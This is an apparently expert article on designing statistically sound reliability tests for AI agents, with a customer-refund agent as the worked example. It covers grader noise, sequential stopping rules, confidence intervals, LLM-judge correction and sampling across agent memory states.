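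The same study describes an industrial partner's monitoring tool, whose rule for labelling tests would not suit agents. The tool labels a test "flaky" if it has failed in the last 400 builds but never five times in a row, and "mostly broken" if it has failed five times in a row but also passed. An agent with a steady pass rate of 0.7 has about a 50% chance of failing five times in a row somewhere in 400 runs, so its label would depend on luck.

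Different tests can also fail together. In *Systemic Flakiness* (2025), Parry, Hilton and colleagues found that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters with shared causes, averaging 13.5 tests each. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) notes that Parry and colleagues had earlier identified network problems as a common cause. If 14 refund tests fail in the same minute because the payment service is down, the tester has found one outage rather than 14 weaknesses in the agent.

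Whether a tester should keep conditions fixed across runs depends on what the tester wants to measure. Facebook fixes the configuration and the versions of outside services during retries, so that a changed result reflects the test's own instability. A tester who wants an agent's pass rate from one snapshot should do the same. To learn how often the agent will succeed in ordinary use, the tester needs runs on different days and machines. Developers interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) similarly wanted tools that rerun tests under various system configurations.

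### What quarantine can hide

Teams often quarantine unreliable tests, meaning that their failures no longer block code changes. Facebook, for instance, stops using a badly deteriorated test to check code changes until its owner improves it. This saves other developers from false alarms and gives the owner a reason to fix the test.

However, an unstable test may be failing because of a real bug, which would remain if the team removed the test. In the study by Luo and colleagues, 38 of the 161 fixes (24%) changed the program as well as the test, and 94% of those repaired a real bug. In Hive, a data-processing system, several tests failed occasionally because one part of the program could change a table of settings while another was reading it.

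For agents, quarantine also distorts the score. Suppose an agent always passes 60 of 100 tasks, always fails 10, and passes the other 30 half the time. Its average pass rate is 0.75. If the team sets aside the 30 unstable tasks, the rate rises to 60/70, or 0.86, although the agent has not improved. The new rate also leaves out the tasks on which the agent is least predictable. If a task's results are too noisy to justify blocking a release, the team can still run it and include it in the published rate.

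### Separating the agent's variation from the test's

In ordinary software, variation in a test is usually a fault to remove. For example, developers can make a test reliable by replacing a fixed two-second pause with an instruction to wait until the server responds. An agent's variation is part of what the tester is measuring, and fixing one seed would remove it. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020) similarly noted that randomness is inherent in machine-learning and probabilistic software, so its tests may be flaky for different reasons from those in earlier studies.

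The harness (the program that sets up and runs the test) and the grader can still be flaky in the ordinary sense. A grader might check the database before a refund has finished processing, or a language model used as a judge might give different verdicts on the same reply. Luo and colleagues also describe tests that accept only some of a program's correct behaviours. A grader has the same fault if it expects "refund approved" and fails an agent that writes "your refund has gone through".

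The way to tell these problems apart is to hold the agent's behaviour fixed and repeat everything else.

| Check | What stays fixed | Likely source if results vary |
|---|---|---|
| Grade one saved outcome 20 times | everything the agent did | the grader |
| Replay a recorded run 20 times | model and tool responses | the scaffold or the replay program |
| Have a script carry out the correct steps 100 times | the actions | the environment, the live tools or the grader |
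| Run the agent from one snapshot with fresh seeds | the starting state | the agent, if the other checks gave steady results |

The script takes the model's place and issues the same correct refund every time, so it should always pass. Facebook uses the simplest possible test in the same framework as a similar baseline for a real test. For some frameworks that test whole applications, even the simplest test had a flakiness score of up to 10%. Once a real test's score falls to the baseline, improving the test further is pointless without a better framework.

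A second script should make a known mistake, such as refunding the wrong amount, to show how often the test passes bad work. If m is the share of correct runs that the test marks as failures, and w is the share of incorrect runs that it marks as passes, then

observed pass rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × w

where p is the agent's true pass rate. Solving for p gives

p = (observed pass rate − w) / (1 − m − w)

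If the test fails 5% of correct runs and passes 2% of incorrect ones, an observed pass rate of 0.80 means a true rate of about 0.84. This correction assumes that the test makes the same mistakes with the agent as with the scripts. That may not hold if a script finishes in ten seconds while the agent works for twenty minutes, because the agent has more time to encounter an outage. Adding pauses to the script makes the comparison fairer.

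Repetition won't expose a grader that is wrong in the same way every time. If it always rejects a valid wording, all 20 gradings will agree and the agent will seem to fail consistently. To catch this, someone has to read a sample of the passes and failures and compare them with the written criterion.

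## Setting a statistical rule for acceptance

Once the grader and the environment give steady results, the remaining variation comes from the agent. Suppose an operator wants a refund agent to have a pass rate of at least 0.85, and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs. The observed rate of 0.90 does not prove that the agent meets the requirement, because an agent with a true rate of only 0.80 would pass 45 or more runs about 5% of the time. The tester therefore needs a rule, fixed before the first run, for deciding from such counts whether to accept the agent.

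The calculations below assume that every run starts from the same snapshot, uses its own seed, and does not affect any other run. The verdict therefore applies only under those conditions, including that one memory state.

### Four numbers to choose first

The operator sets a required pass rate, say 0.90, and then chooses the smallest shortfall the test should detect. Reliably telling an agent at 0.89 from one at 0.90 would take about 8,000 runs. If only a drop to 0.80 would be a serious problem, about 100 runs are enough. Jarmak advises testers to choose the smallest difference that would change their decision and to write it down before the results arrive, so that nobody can redefine success to fit them.

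The other two numbers are the error rates for rejecting an agent that meets the requirement and for accepting one with the full shortfall. Suppose the operator tolerates a 5% chance of rejecting an agent at 0.90 and a 10% chance of accepting one at 0.80. If a bad agent would do more harm than a delayed release, the second rate should be the smaller one. An agent between 0.80 and 0.90 may be accepted or rejected.

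These choices determine the number of runs. The tester accepts the agent if its observed pass rate reaches a cut-off. Over n runs, the observed rate of an agent with true rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The cut-off must lie 1.645 standard errors below 0.90, which leaves a 5% chance of a wrong rejection, and 1.282 standard errors above 0.80, which leaves a 10% chance of a wrong acceptance:

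0.90 − 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / n) = 0.80 + 1.282 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / n)

Solving for n gives

n = ((1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4) / 0.10)² = 101.2

The test therefore needs 102 runs, and the agent must pass at least 87 of them. The formula approximates the observed rate as normally distributed. The exact error rates for the 102-run test are 4.7% and 11.0%. A test of 110 runs that allows up to 16 failures keeps both rates within their limits. Halving the shortfall to 0.05 raises the number of runs needed to about 362.

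### A verdict that can be undecided

The 102-run test always ends in acceptance or rejection, and an agent with a true rate of 0.85 would get each about half the time. An operator who wants strong evidence that the rate is at least 0.85 can use a confidence interval instead. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, bases three verdicts on it:

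- pass if the lower end is at or above the required rate;
- fail if the upper end is below it;
- undecided otherwise.

The framework uses the Wilson interval, which contains every rate p that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate p̂. "Reasonably compatible" means that p̂ lies within z standard errors of p, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

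(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 45 passes in 50 runs, this works out as (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or 0.79 to 0.96.

| Passes | Wilson 95% interval | Verdict at a required rate of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 0.79 to 0.96 | undecided |
| 90 of 100 | 0.83 to 0.94 | undecided |
| 180 of 200 | 0.85 to 0.93 | pass |
| 75 of 100 | 0.66 to 0.82 | fail |

The third result only just passes, and one more failure would have left it undecided. Under this strict rule, an agent at exactly 0.85 passes a 200-run test less than 3% of the time, but an agent at 0.90 passes only 56% of the time. Giving the better agent a 90% chance of passing takes about 470 runs. Good agents will therefore often get an undecided verdict in small tests, so the plan should state whether that verdict leads to more runs, a restricted release or no release.

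Many evaluations use a simpler interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is unreliable in small tests. If an agent passes 20 runs out of 20, the standard error is zero, so the interval is 1.00 to 1.00. The Wilson interval is 0.84 to 1.00, which leaves even this agent undecided at 0.85. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). With 100 results per evaluation, the simpler 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one did well even with very few results.

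The Wilson interval can also fall short of its 95% coverage target. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that its coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the target, but fell as low as 89% with 11 results and a true rate of 0.95. The Clopper–Pearson interval almost always reaches 95% but is somewhat wider. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results.

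### Failures that must almost never happen

A pass rate of 0.90 doesn't measure how serious the failures in the other 10% of runs are. If the agent sends money to unverified accounts in some of them, the operator needs a separate and much stricter limit on that kind of failure. Tests for such failures usually find none, so the operator has to decide how many failure-free runs are enough.

The rerun formula for flaky tests gives the number of clean runs needed for acceptance. An agent that makes the severe mistake in 5% of runs has less than a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without it. So 59 clean runs support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. A limit of 1% requires 299 clean runs.

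An agent's failure rate has to be far below the limit for it to be likely to pass. An agent that makes the mistake once in 1,000 runs, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. To have a 90% chance of passing, it must fail no more than about once in 2,800 runs.

A tester can allow for one failure and still support the same 1% limit by planning a longer test of 473 runs. But the tester has to choose between the two plans in advance. If the tester starts with 299 runs and extends to 473 when exactly one fails, an agent with a 1% failure rate gets a second chance to pass, and its probability of acceptance rises from 5% to 7.6%.

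The runs also have to give the agent an opportunity to make the mistake. If only one customer in ten is unverified, 299 ordinary refund requests contain about 30 relevant cases, which is only enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 10% in those cases.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

If an agent fails its first ten runs, the tester doesn't need to run it another 92 times. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the tester check the results after every run and still control the error rates. It uses the same four numbers as the fixed test.

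The tester keeps a running ratio, starting at 1:

ratio = probability of the results so far if the rate is 0.80 / probability if the rate is 0.90

Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.80/0.90, or 0.889, and each failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.10, or 2. Testing stops with a rejection if the ratio rises to an upper boundary B, and with an acceptance if it falls to a lower boundary A.

The target error rates determine both boundaries. Any series of results that ends in rejection is at least B times as likely from an agent at 0.80 as from one at 0.90, so the overall chance of rejection is also at least B times as high for the worse agent. The operator wants that chance to be 0.90 for the worse agent and 0.05 for the better one, so B is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The same reasoning for acceptances gives A = 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. The last run can carry the ratio slightly past a boundary, so the actual error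 rates won't be exactly 5% and 10%, but they can't exceed 5.6% and 10.5%.

The rule accepts an agent after 20 runs with no failures and rejects one after five runs with no passes. Each failure cancels out about six passes.

The average length of the test follows from the logarithm of the ratio, because each run then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For an agent at 0.90, the average change per run is

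0.90 × ln(0.889) + 0.10 × ln(2) = −0.0367

The logarithm starts at 0 and finishes near ln(0.105) = −2.25 in 95% of tests and near ln(18) = 2.89 in the other 5%, for an average of −1.99. Dividing this by the average change per run, −0.0367, gives about 54 runs. For an agent at 0.80, the average change is 0.0444 and the average finish is 2.38, which also gives about 54. The sequential test therefore needs about half as many runs, on average, as the fixed one.

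The test takes longest for agents whose success rate is between the two rates, averaging about 80 runs near 0.855, and by chance it can take well over 102. The tester should set a maximum number of runs and record a test that reaches it as undecided. This can't increase either error rate, since it only removes chances to cross a boundary.

Bhardwaj uses this test with the same four numbers, but gives 109 runs for the fixed test and, for the sequential one, averages of 52 for a good agent and 34 for a bad one. These figures don't follow from the paper's formulas. The formula it cites for the fixed test gives 190, because it includes a factor of 2 meant for comparing two versions. The sequential formulas give an average of 54 for both agents, once a sign error in one of them is corrected. A team that planned for 34 runs to catch a bad agent would often use them all before the test reached a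 decision.

The paper's experiments are also less informative than the reported reduction in test runs suggests. Bhardwaj, an independent researcher and the sole author, ran 7,605 trials with five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and code generation). Every run in the main comparison passed, and without failures the sequential test always stops at the same point, in this case after 22 runs. That is 78% fewer than a fixed test of 100, but the reduction applies to agents that never fail.

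Both pass-or-fail methods had a detection rate of zero because the pass rate had not dropped. A third method compared "fingerprints", lists of numbers that describe each run's tool use, length and cost. It detected differences in 86% of tests according to the results table, or 79% according to another passage. However, a change in the fingerprint may be harmless, and Bhardwaj had not yet tested agents with deliberately introduced faults. The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing old recordings, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that checking a new version for a lower pass rate requires new runs.

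### Stopping when the result looks good

The sequential test requires stronger evidence to allow for repeated checking. A tester who checks an ordinary interval after each batch and stops at the first pass makes no such allowance. If the table of Wilson intervals described a single test, extended from 50 runs to 100 and then to 200, an agent at exactly 0.85 would have three chances to pass. Its probability of passing would rise from under 3% to about 5%. With no limit on the number of checks, it would eventually pass.

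*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials that divides the test into a planned number of batches. In its version, the tester applies the same stricter threshold after every batch. With five checks, a difference has to exceed about 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. Without this adjustment, the rate would be about 14%. The tester can stop when the score is clearly above or below the requirement, or when a useful result has become unlikely.

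Another approach is to stop testing when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that applies this rule to single test items and to groups of them. In nine trials planned to run about 200 items ten times each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. Stopping early changed the overall score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

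Stopping early can miss rare events, so optstop treats its estimate as five times less precise when the measured success rate is below 1%. This safeguard suits tests for dangerous abilities, where a single success matters. For a refund agent, the rare event is a failure, so a pass rate of 99.5% would not trigger the safeguard. The tester would have to score wrong payments as "successes" to trigger it.

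### Running many tests at once

An agent usually has to pass a set of tests, and the chance of a wrong rejection grows with the number of tests. Suppose an agent meets the requirement on all 50 tests, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one test rejects the agent. A team that blocks a release after any failed test would therefore block most good versions.

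The Holm correction, which Bhardwaj adopts, limits the chance of any false alarm across the set to 5%. For each test, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if the agent met the requirement. To count as a failure, the test with the smallest p-value must fall below 0.05/50, the second smallest below 0.05/49, and so on. The tester stops at the first test that misses its threshold and treats it and the rest as undecided. These stricter thresholds make real shortfalls harder to detect, so each test needs more runs.

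Adding tests doesn't increase the chance of a wrong acceptance if the agent must positively pass every one. An agent with a serious shortfall on one test has at most a 10% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 10% chance of passing them all. The chance of a wrong acceptance does increase when a team submits one version after another. If ten versions all have a true rate of 0.80 and each has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one is accepted. The team should therefore record every version it tested and check the successful one again with fresh runs.

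### Comparing two versions

Testing a new version against an old one takes more runs than testing it against a fixed requirement, because both pass rates are uncertain. To detect a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 with the same error rates, Bhardwaj's formula gives 215 runs of each version, or 430 in total, compared with 102 for the fixed requirement.

The framework reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least 0.10. If the true drop is exactly 0.10, the observed drop will be smaller about half the time, so the second condition reduces the chance of detection to about 50%, well below the 90% that the paper claims to prove.

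Giving both versions the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each version tries the same 100 tasks once. Both pass 70 and both fail 12. The new version alone passes 13, and the old one alone passes 5, so the new version leads by 83 to 75. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a 95% interval for the lead of −3 to +19 points. With the pairing, only the 18 tasks on which the versions disagree contribute to the variance:

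variance of the lead = ((13 + 5)/100 − 0.08²) / 100 = 0.00174

The interval narrows to between about 0 and 16 points. That still isn't quite enough to rule out equal performance.

If each version runs several times on each task, the tester should first average the repeats for each task. Jarmak did this when repeating the comparison in which a lead of 0.054 nearly vanished. Three runs per version on five tasks therefore gave five paired differences, not 15. The test statistic was 2.41, below the 2.776 required for five pairs. Treating the repeats as separate tasks would have overstated the evidence.

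#### How many repeats

A team with a fixed benchmark often asks how many times to run the whole set. Bjarnason and colleagues, who measured how much scores vary between such runs, derive the number from three quantities: the difference to detect (Δ), the standard deviation of the total score between runs (σ) and the error rates. When each version's score is an average over n runs, their difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Rearranging gives

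n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

The median standard deviation in their data was about 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so detecting the 1-point gain takes 36,000 attempts across both versions. A 1-point gain would take 8 runs to detect at the smallest standard deviation in the data, 0.7 points, and 51 at the largest, 1.8 points.

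The tester has to know σ in advance, and Jarmak cites advice to estimate it from at least 20 pilot runs. For large gains, the formula sometimes gives one run per version. This is safe only if the estimate of σ is sound, because variability can't be estimated from a single run. Jarmak also warns that small studies exaggerate gains, because when a test has little chance of detecting a real gain, the gains that reach significance tend to be those inflated by luck.

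The formula covers only variation between runs on the same tasks, so a reliable 1-point gain on those 500 tasks may not carry over to others.

### What to measure besides success

Two agents with the same pass rate can differ in how consistently they succeed, what each run costs and how much damage their failures do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers variation between repeated runs, and robustness covers the effects of tool faults, changed data formats and rephrased instructions. Predictability covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often and how seriously the agent breaks rules.

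They applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 research tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Most agents coped well with tool faults, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in the wording of a request. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, so the scaffolds may explain part of this pattern.

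#### Consistency can reward failure

For outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take each task's observed pass rate p̂ and average the following quantity over all tasks:

(2p̂ − 1)²

The consistency score is 0 if the agent passes half its runs and 1 if it always passes or always fails. An agent that answers every request with an error message would therefore get a perfect consistency score, and it would score well on safety too, because it takes no action. The measure deliberately separates consistency from success, which helps with diagnosis, but an acceptance rule also needs a minimum pass rate.

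Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.5 on a task should have a consistency score of 0, but its expected score with five runs is 0.2. This is because the observed pass rate differs from 0.5 by chance, and the score squares that difference, so a deviation in either direction raises it.

Agents tended to use a similar mix of tools each time but in a different order. The change in order may not matter to a customer who gets the right refund, but it makes an agent harder to audit.

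#### Cost and severity

Rabanser and colleagues measure resource consistency with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of cost, time or another resource divided by its average. They found large variation, especially on GAIA. For budgeting, it may be simpler to set a limit per run and measure the proportion of runs that stay within it. The Wilson verdict also works for this proportion.

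Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the frequency of violations and their average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious violation, such as an unauthorised payment, in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs. The researchers treat safety as a separate constraint and leave it out of their overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too, as the example shows. The most recent models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

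An operator can avoid these problems by giving each property its own requirement and accepting the agent only if it meets all of them. For the refund agent, the rule might look like this:

| Property | Requirement | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund decision | at least 85% of runs | 180 of 200 |
| Cost under $0.50 | at least 95% of runs | 197 of 200 |
| Payment to an unverified account | under 1% of attempts by such accounts | none in 299 |

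### When the grader makes mistakes

All these rules count passes and failures, so they depend on accurate grading. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised agents' accuracy markedly. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because the grader no longer marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

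Language models that act as judges make mistakes of their own, and these don't average out over more runs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an example of a judge that wrongly fails 10% of correct answers and wrongly passes 30% of incorrect ones. It overstates any true pass rate below 0.75 and understates any above it. (Bhardwaj suggests that the observed rate is the agent's accuracy multiplied by the judge's, but that leaves out the wrong answers that the judge passes.)

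The correction for a test that fails good runs and passes bad ones also works for a judge, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for this case. The tester estimates the judge's two error rates from a sample of runs graded by people, so the corrected pass rate is subject to sampling error from both that sample and the test. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that accounts for both, which can change the verdict. Suppose a judge passes 180 of 200 refund runs, enough to meet a required rate of 0.85. People then check 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs and find that the judge passed 48 of the correct ones and 15 of the incorrect ones. The corrected pass rate rises slightly, from 0.90 to 0.91, but the interval widens from between 0.85 and 0.93 to between 0.81 and 1.00. The verdict is now undecided because the lower end of the interval is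 below the required rate.

Even unlimited runs of the agent would shrink the margin of error only from about 0.115 to 0.094, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 correct runs that people checked. Spending the money on more human checks makes more sense. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect runs, then using the results to decide which kind to check more.

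#### Judges that favour one version

The judge's mistakes don't cancel out in a comparison if it is more lenient towards one version, perhaps because that version's replies are longer or sound more confident. The judge may agree with people on nearly every reply and still have a slight preference, which will appear as a significant difference between the versions if the test is large enough. In simulations, Arawjo found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical ratings, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement between the judge and people was "almost perfect".

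Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, the tester takes the judge's average score over all runs and adds the average difference (human minus judge) on a smaller sample graded by both. Doing this separately for each version corrects for any preference the judge shows for one version in that sample. Arawjo suggests that the method is worthwhile if the judge's scores explain at least 40% of the variation in human scores, and that a judge whose scores explain less than 20% is too poor to use.

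The human-graded sample has to resemble the runs in the test. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the scores of two versions separately, using 288 checked results to adjust scores on 300 other items. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197, so it was unclear which version was better. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval, but the comparison would still have relied on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on the checked results as on the other items. In another comparison from the same study, changing seven of 600 labels erased the difference. Without any new runs, a tester can count how many grades would have to change to reverse the verdict, then have people review at least that many of the doubtful ones.

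## Extending a result to untested conditions and later dates

Suppose a company supplies the refund agent to 800 shops, and each shop's copy builds up its own memory. The company needs more than a verdict from one snapshot, because it wants to know how well the agent works across all the shops and how long it can rely on the answer.

### Runs that share a memory

The company could choose 20 shops at random, copy their memories and run the agent ten times from each copy on that shop's recent requests. These 200 results contain less information than one result from each of 200 shops. If a memory holds a misleading note about refunds, the ten runs that start from it will tend to fail together.

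As with tasks, the variance of a result has two parts: σ_b² for differences in the true pass rate between memory states, and σ_w² for differences among runs from the same state. The intraclass correlation is the between-state share of the total:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

At a correlation of 0, every memory gives the same pass rate. At 1, all runs from a given memory have the same result, so a second run adds nothing. For M memories with N runs each, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

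M × N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With 20 memories, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3 between runs from the same memory, the 200 runs are equivalent to 200 / 3.7, or about 54, independent runs. At a pass rate of 0.90, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points, while a tester who treated all 200 runs as independent would report 2.1. More runs from the same 20 memories can't raise the equivalent number of independent runs above 20 / 0.3, or about 67.

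### Measured correlations

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this correlation for tasks, not memory states. They ran two models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of general assistants. The correlation on GAIA's three difficulty levels was 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30 for GPT-4o, and 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63 for GPT-5. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight set-ups. It could be quite different for memory states, so a tester has to estimate it from a pilot.

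Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of a consistent agent and advise against trusting a gain in accuracy unless the correlation rises too. This is risky because a consistent agent can also have a low correlation. In their own results for the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.30, but its within-question variance was 0.04, less than half of GPT-5's 0.09. GPT-4o was right only 6.6% of the time, so it failed nearly every question consistently, and its correlation was low because its results hardly differed between questions. For memory states, a high correlation is usually undesirable because it means that the agent's success depends heavily on which memory it has.

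A small pilot also tends to overestimate the correlation. GPT-4o's correlation on the hardest questions was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. This happens because chance makes the observed averages differ even when the true rates are equal. Subtracting σ_w²/N from the variance of the observed averages corrects for this.

One formula in the paper treats all runs as independent, which would make GPT-4o's margin of error on the easiest questions 1.4 points instead of the published 8.7.

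### Dividing the budget between memories and runs

More memories always help more than the same number of extra runs from old ones, but a memory may cost far more than a run. Someone has to copy it, remove personal data and check that the restored copy works. If a memory costs as much as c runs, a total budget of C pays for C / (c + N) memories with N runs each. The variance of the average is then

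(σ_b² + σ_w²/N) × (c + N) / C

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on N. One, σ_b² × N, grows with it, and the other, σ_w² × c / N, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

N = √(c × σ_w² / σ_b²) = √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

For c = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the answer is √116.7, or about 11 runs per memory. The table shows what a budget equivalent to 1,220 runs allows.

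| Runs per memory | Memories | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 5 | 22 | 110 | 50 |
| 11 | 20 | 220 | 55 |
| 20 | 17 | 340 | 51 |
| 50 | 12 | 600 | 38 |

Using 5 to 20 runs per memory is nearly as good as using the best number, 11, so a rough estimate of the correlation is enough for planning. If adding a memory takes no more resources than adding a run, the best number falls to one or two.

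Mustahsan and colleagues consider the case where running a new task takes no more resources than repeating an old one. For a total of 400 runs, they calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. They assume a correlation of about 0.83 between runs of the same task, which is higher than any they measured, but the reduction is still 61% at a correlation of 0.3.

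Researchers in educational and psychological testing call this kind of planning a decision study. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the method to comparisons between agents. It argues that reliability is a property of the thing measured, the range of conditions and the test design together, not of a benchmark alone. A test of 20 memories may be precise enough to estimate the average for all 800 shops but not to choose between two nearly equal versions.

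The formula also assumes that results are equally noisy at every memory. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), results varied more between repeated runs of the same configuration when scores were lower, and 42% of the configurations finished their task in some runs but not in others. A tester may therefore want extra runs at the memories with low scores. The overall figure should then be the average of the shops' pass rates, because pooling all the runs would give the low-scoring shops too much weight.

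### What an average can hide

Suppose the agent handles 98% of requests correctly at 19 of the 20 shops and 40% at the last, for an average of 95%. With ten runs per shop, a typical 95% interval for the average starts at about 88.5%, so the agent would meet a required average of 85%. It would still handle most requests at the last shop incorrectly.

Applying a rule to every tested memory prevents this, but it takes many runs. To show that the rate at one memory is at least 0.85, the tester could do 80 runs and allow up to five failures, which keeps the lower end of the Wilson interval above 0.85. A memory with a true rate of 0.98 passes this test more than 99% of the time, and 20 such memories all pass about 89% of the time. Testing all 20 takes 1,600 runs, and the result applies only to those memories.

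The company could instead try to show that few shops have a bad memory. It might define a bad memory as one with which the agent succeeds at most 40% of the time, and flag any memory with fewer than seven passes in ten runs. A memory with a success rate of exactly 40% goes unflagged about 5% of the time. Allowing for that, if 62 randomly chosen shops produce no flags, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of shops have a bad memory. If 5% of shops did have one, a test of only 20 shops would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none of them.

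| Rule | Example test | What a pass supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 random shops, 10 runs each | average rate of at least 0.85 across all shops | one shop in twenty at 0.40 |
| Every tested memory | 20 memories, 80 runs each, at most 5 failures at each | a rate of at least 0.85 at each of the 20 | any problem at other memories |
| Share of shops | 62 random shops, 10 runs each, at least 7 passes at each | fewer than 5% of shops at 0.40 or below | memories at 0.60, which escape a flag 38% of the time |

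If even one bad shop would be unacceptable, the company has to test every shop or restrict what the agent can do there. The average is more useful for estimating total losses.

### Random and hand-picked memories

The average and share rules both rely on random selection, so the company has to list the shops, let a program choose some at random, and test those even if their memories are awkward to copy. It also has to decide whether to select shops or recent customer requests. Selecting shops gives a small florist the same chance as a department store, while selecting requests favours busy shops. To find out how many customers will get a wrong decision, the company should select requests.

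Twenty weekly snapshots from one shop can show how that shop's agent changes with age. Because they all come from a single history, they can't replace data from 20 shops or provide a margin of error for the other 799 shops.

Hand-picked memories are better for finding faults. A tester can choose the largest memory, one with contradictory policies and one that a customer has tried to manipulate. If the agent fails with two of ten such memories, the company has learned about two faults, but it can't infer that 20% of shops have them. If the agent passes with all ten, it has handled ten known difficulties. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the range of memory states a test set covers. They also report that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent's tests are sufficient, so a long list of covered states can't yet replace a random sample.

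Even a random sample can't cover conditions that are absent from the population. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks (94.9%) but ranked fourth on very long ones (66.7%). A company that tested its agent only on ordinary refunds would have little evidence about how it would handle a dispute that takes 200 steps. Similarly, a sample of an agent's memories from November represents only that month.

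### Changes that call for new tests

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs evidence, a definition of failure and a stated range of operating conditions. They consider the evidence valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. When a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, they want the team to document the change and retest the affected parts.

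The team has to know exactly what it tested to notice a change. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) proposes a record that separates a component's lasting identity from its revisions. A prompt can keep the name "Refund prompt" for years, while each revision has its own identifier and a fingerprint of its contents. A release baseline lists the exact revisions that make up one version of the agent.

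| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version | all of them, including the tests of memory age if the same model also writes the memory |
| Prompt or scaffold | the pass-rate test, with the same memories and requests for both versions |
| Code behind a tool | runs that call the tool |
| Description of a tool | all pass-rate tests, because the model reads the description in every run |
| Memory compaction or migration | the migration check, then the pass-rate test wherever the agent receives different text |
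| Memory older or larger than any tested | fixed probes from new snapshots at that age |
| New kinds of request, shop or refund policy | a new random sample that includes them |

Adding memory to an agent that had none also belongs on this list, even when the memory is meant to improve the agent. The memory scaffold in *Beyond pass@1* made none of the ten models more reliable on long tasks, and it made six of them worse.

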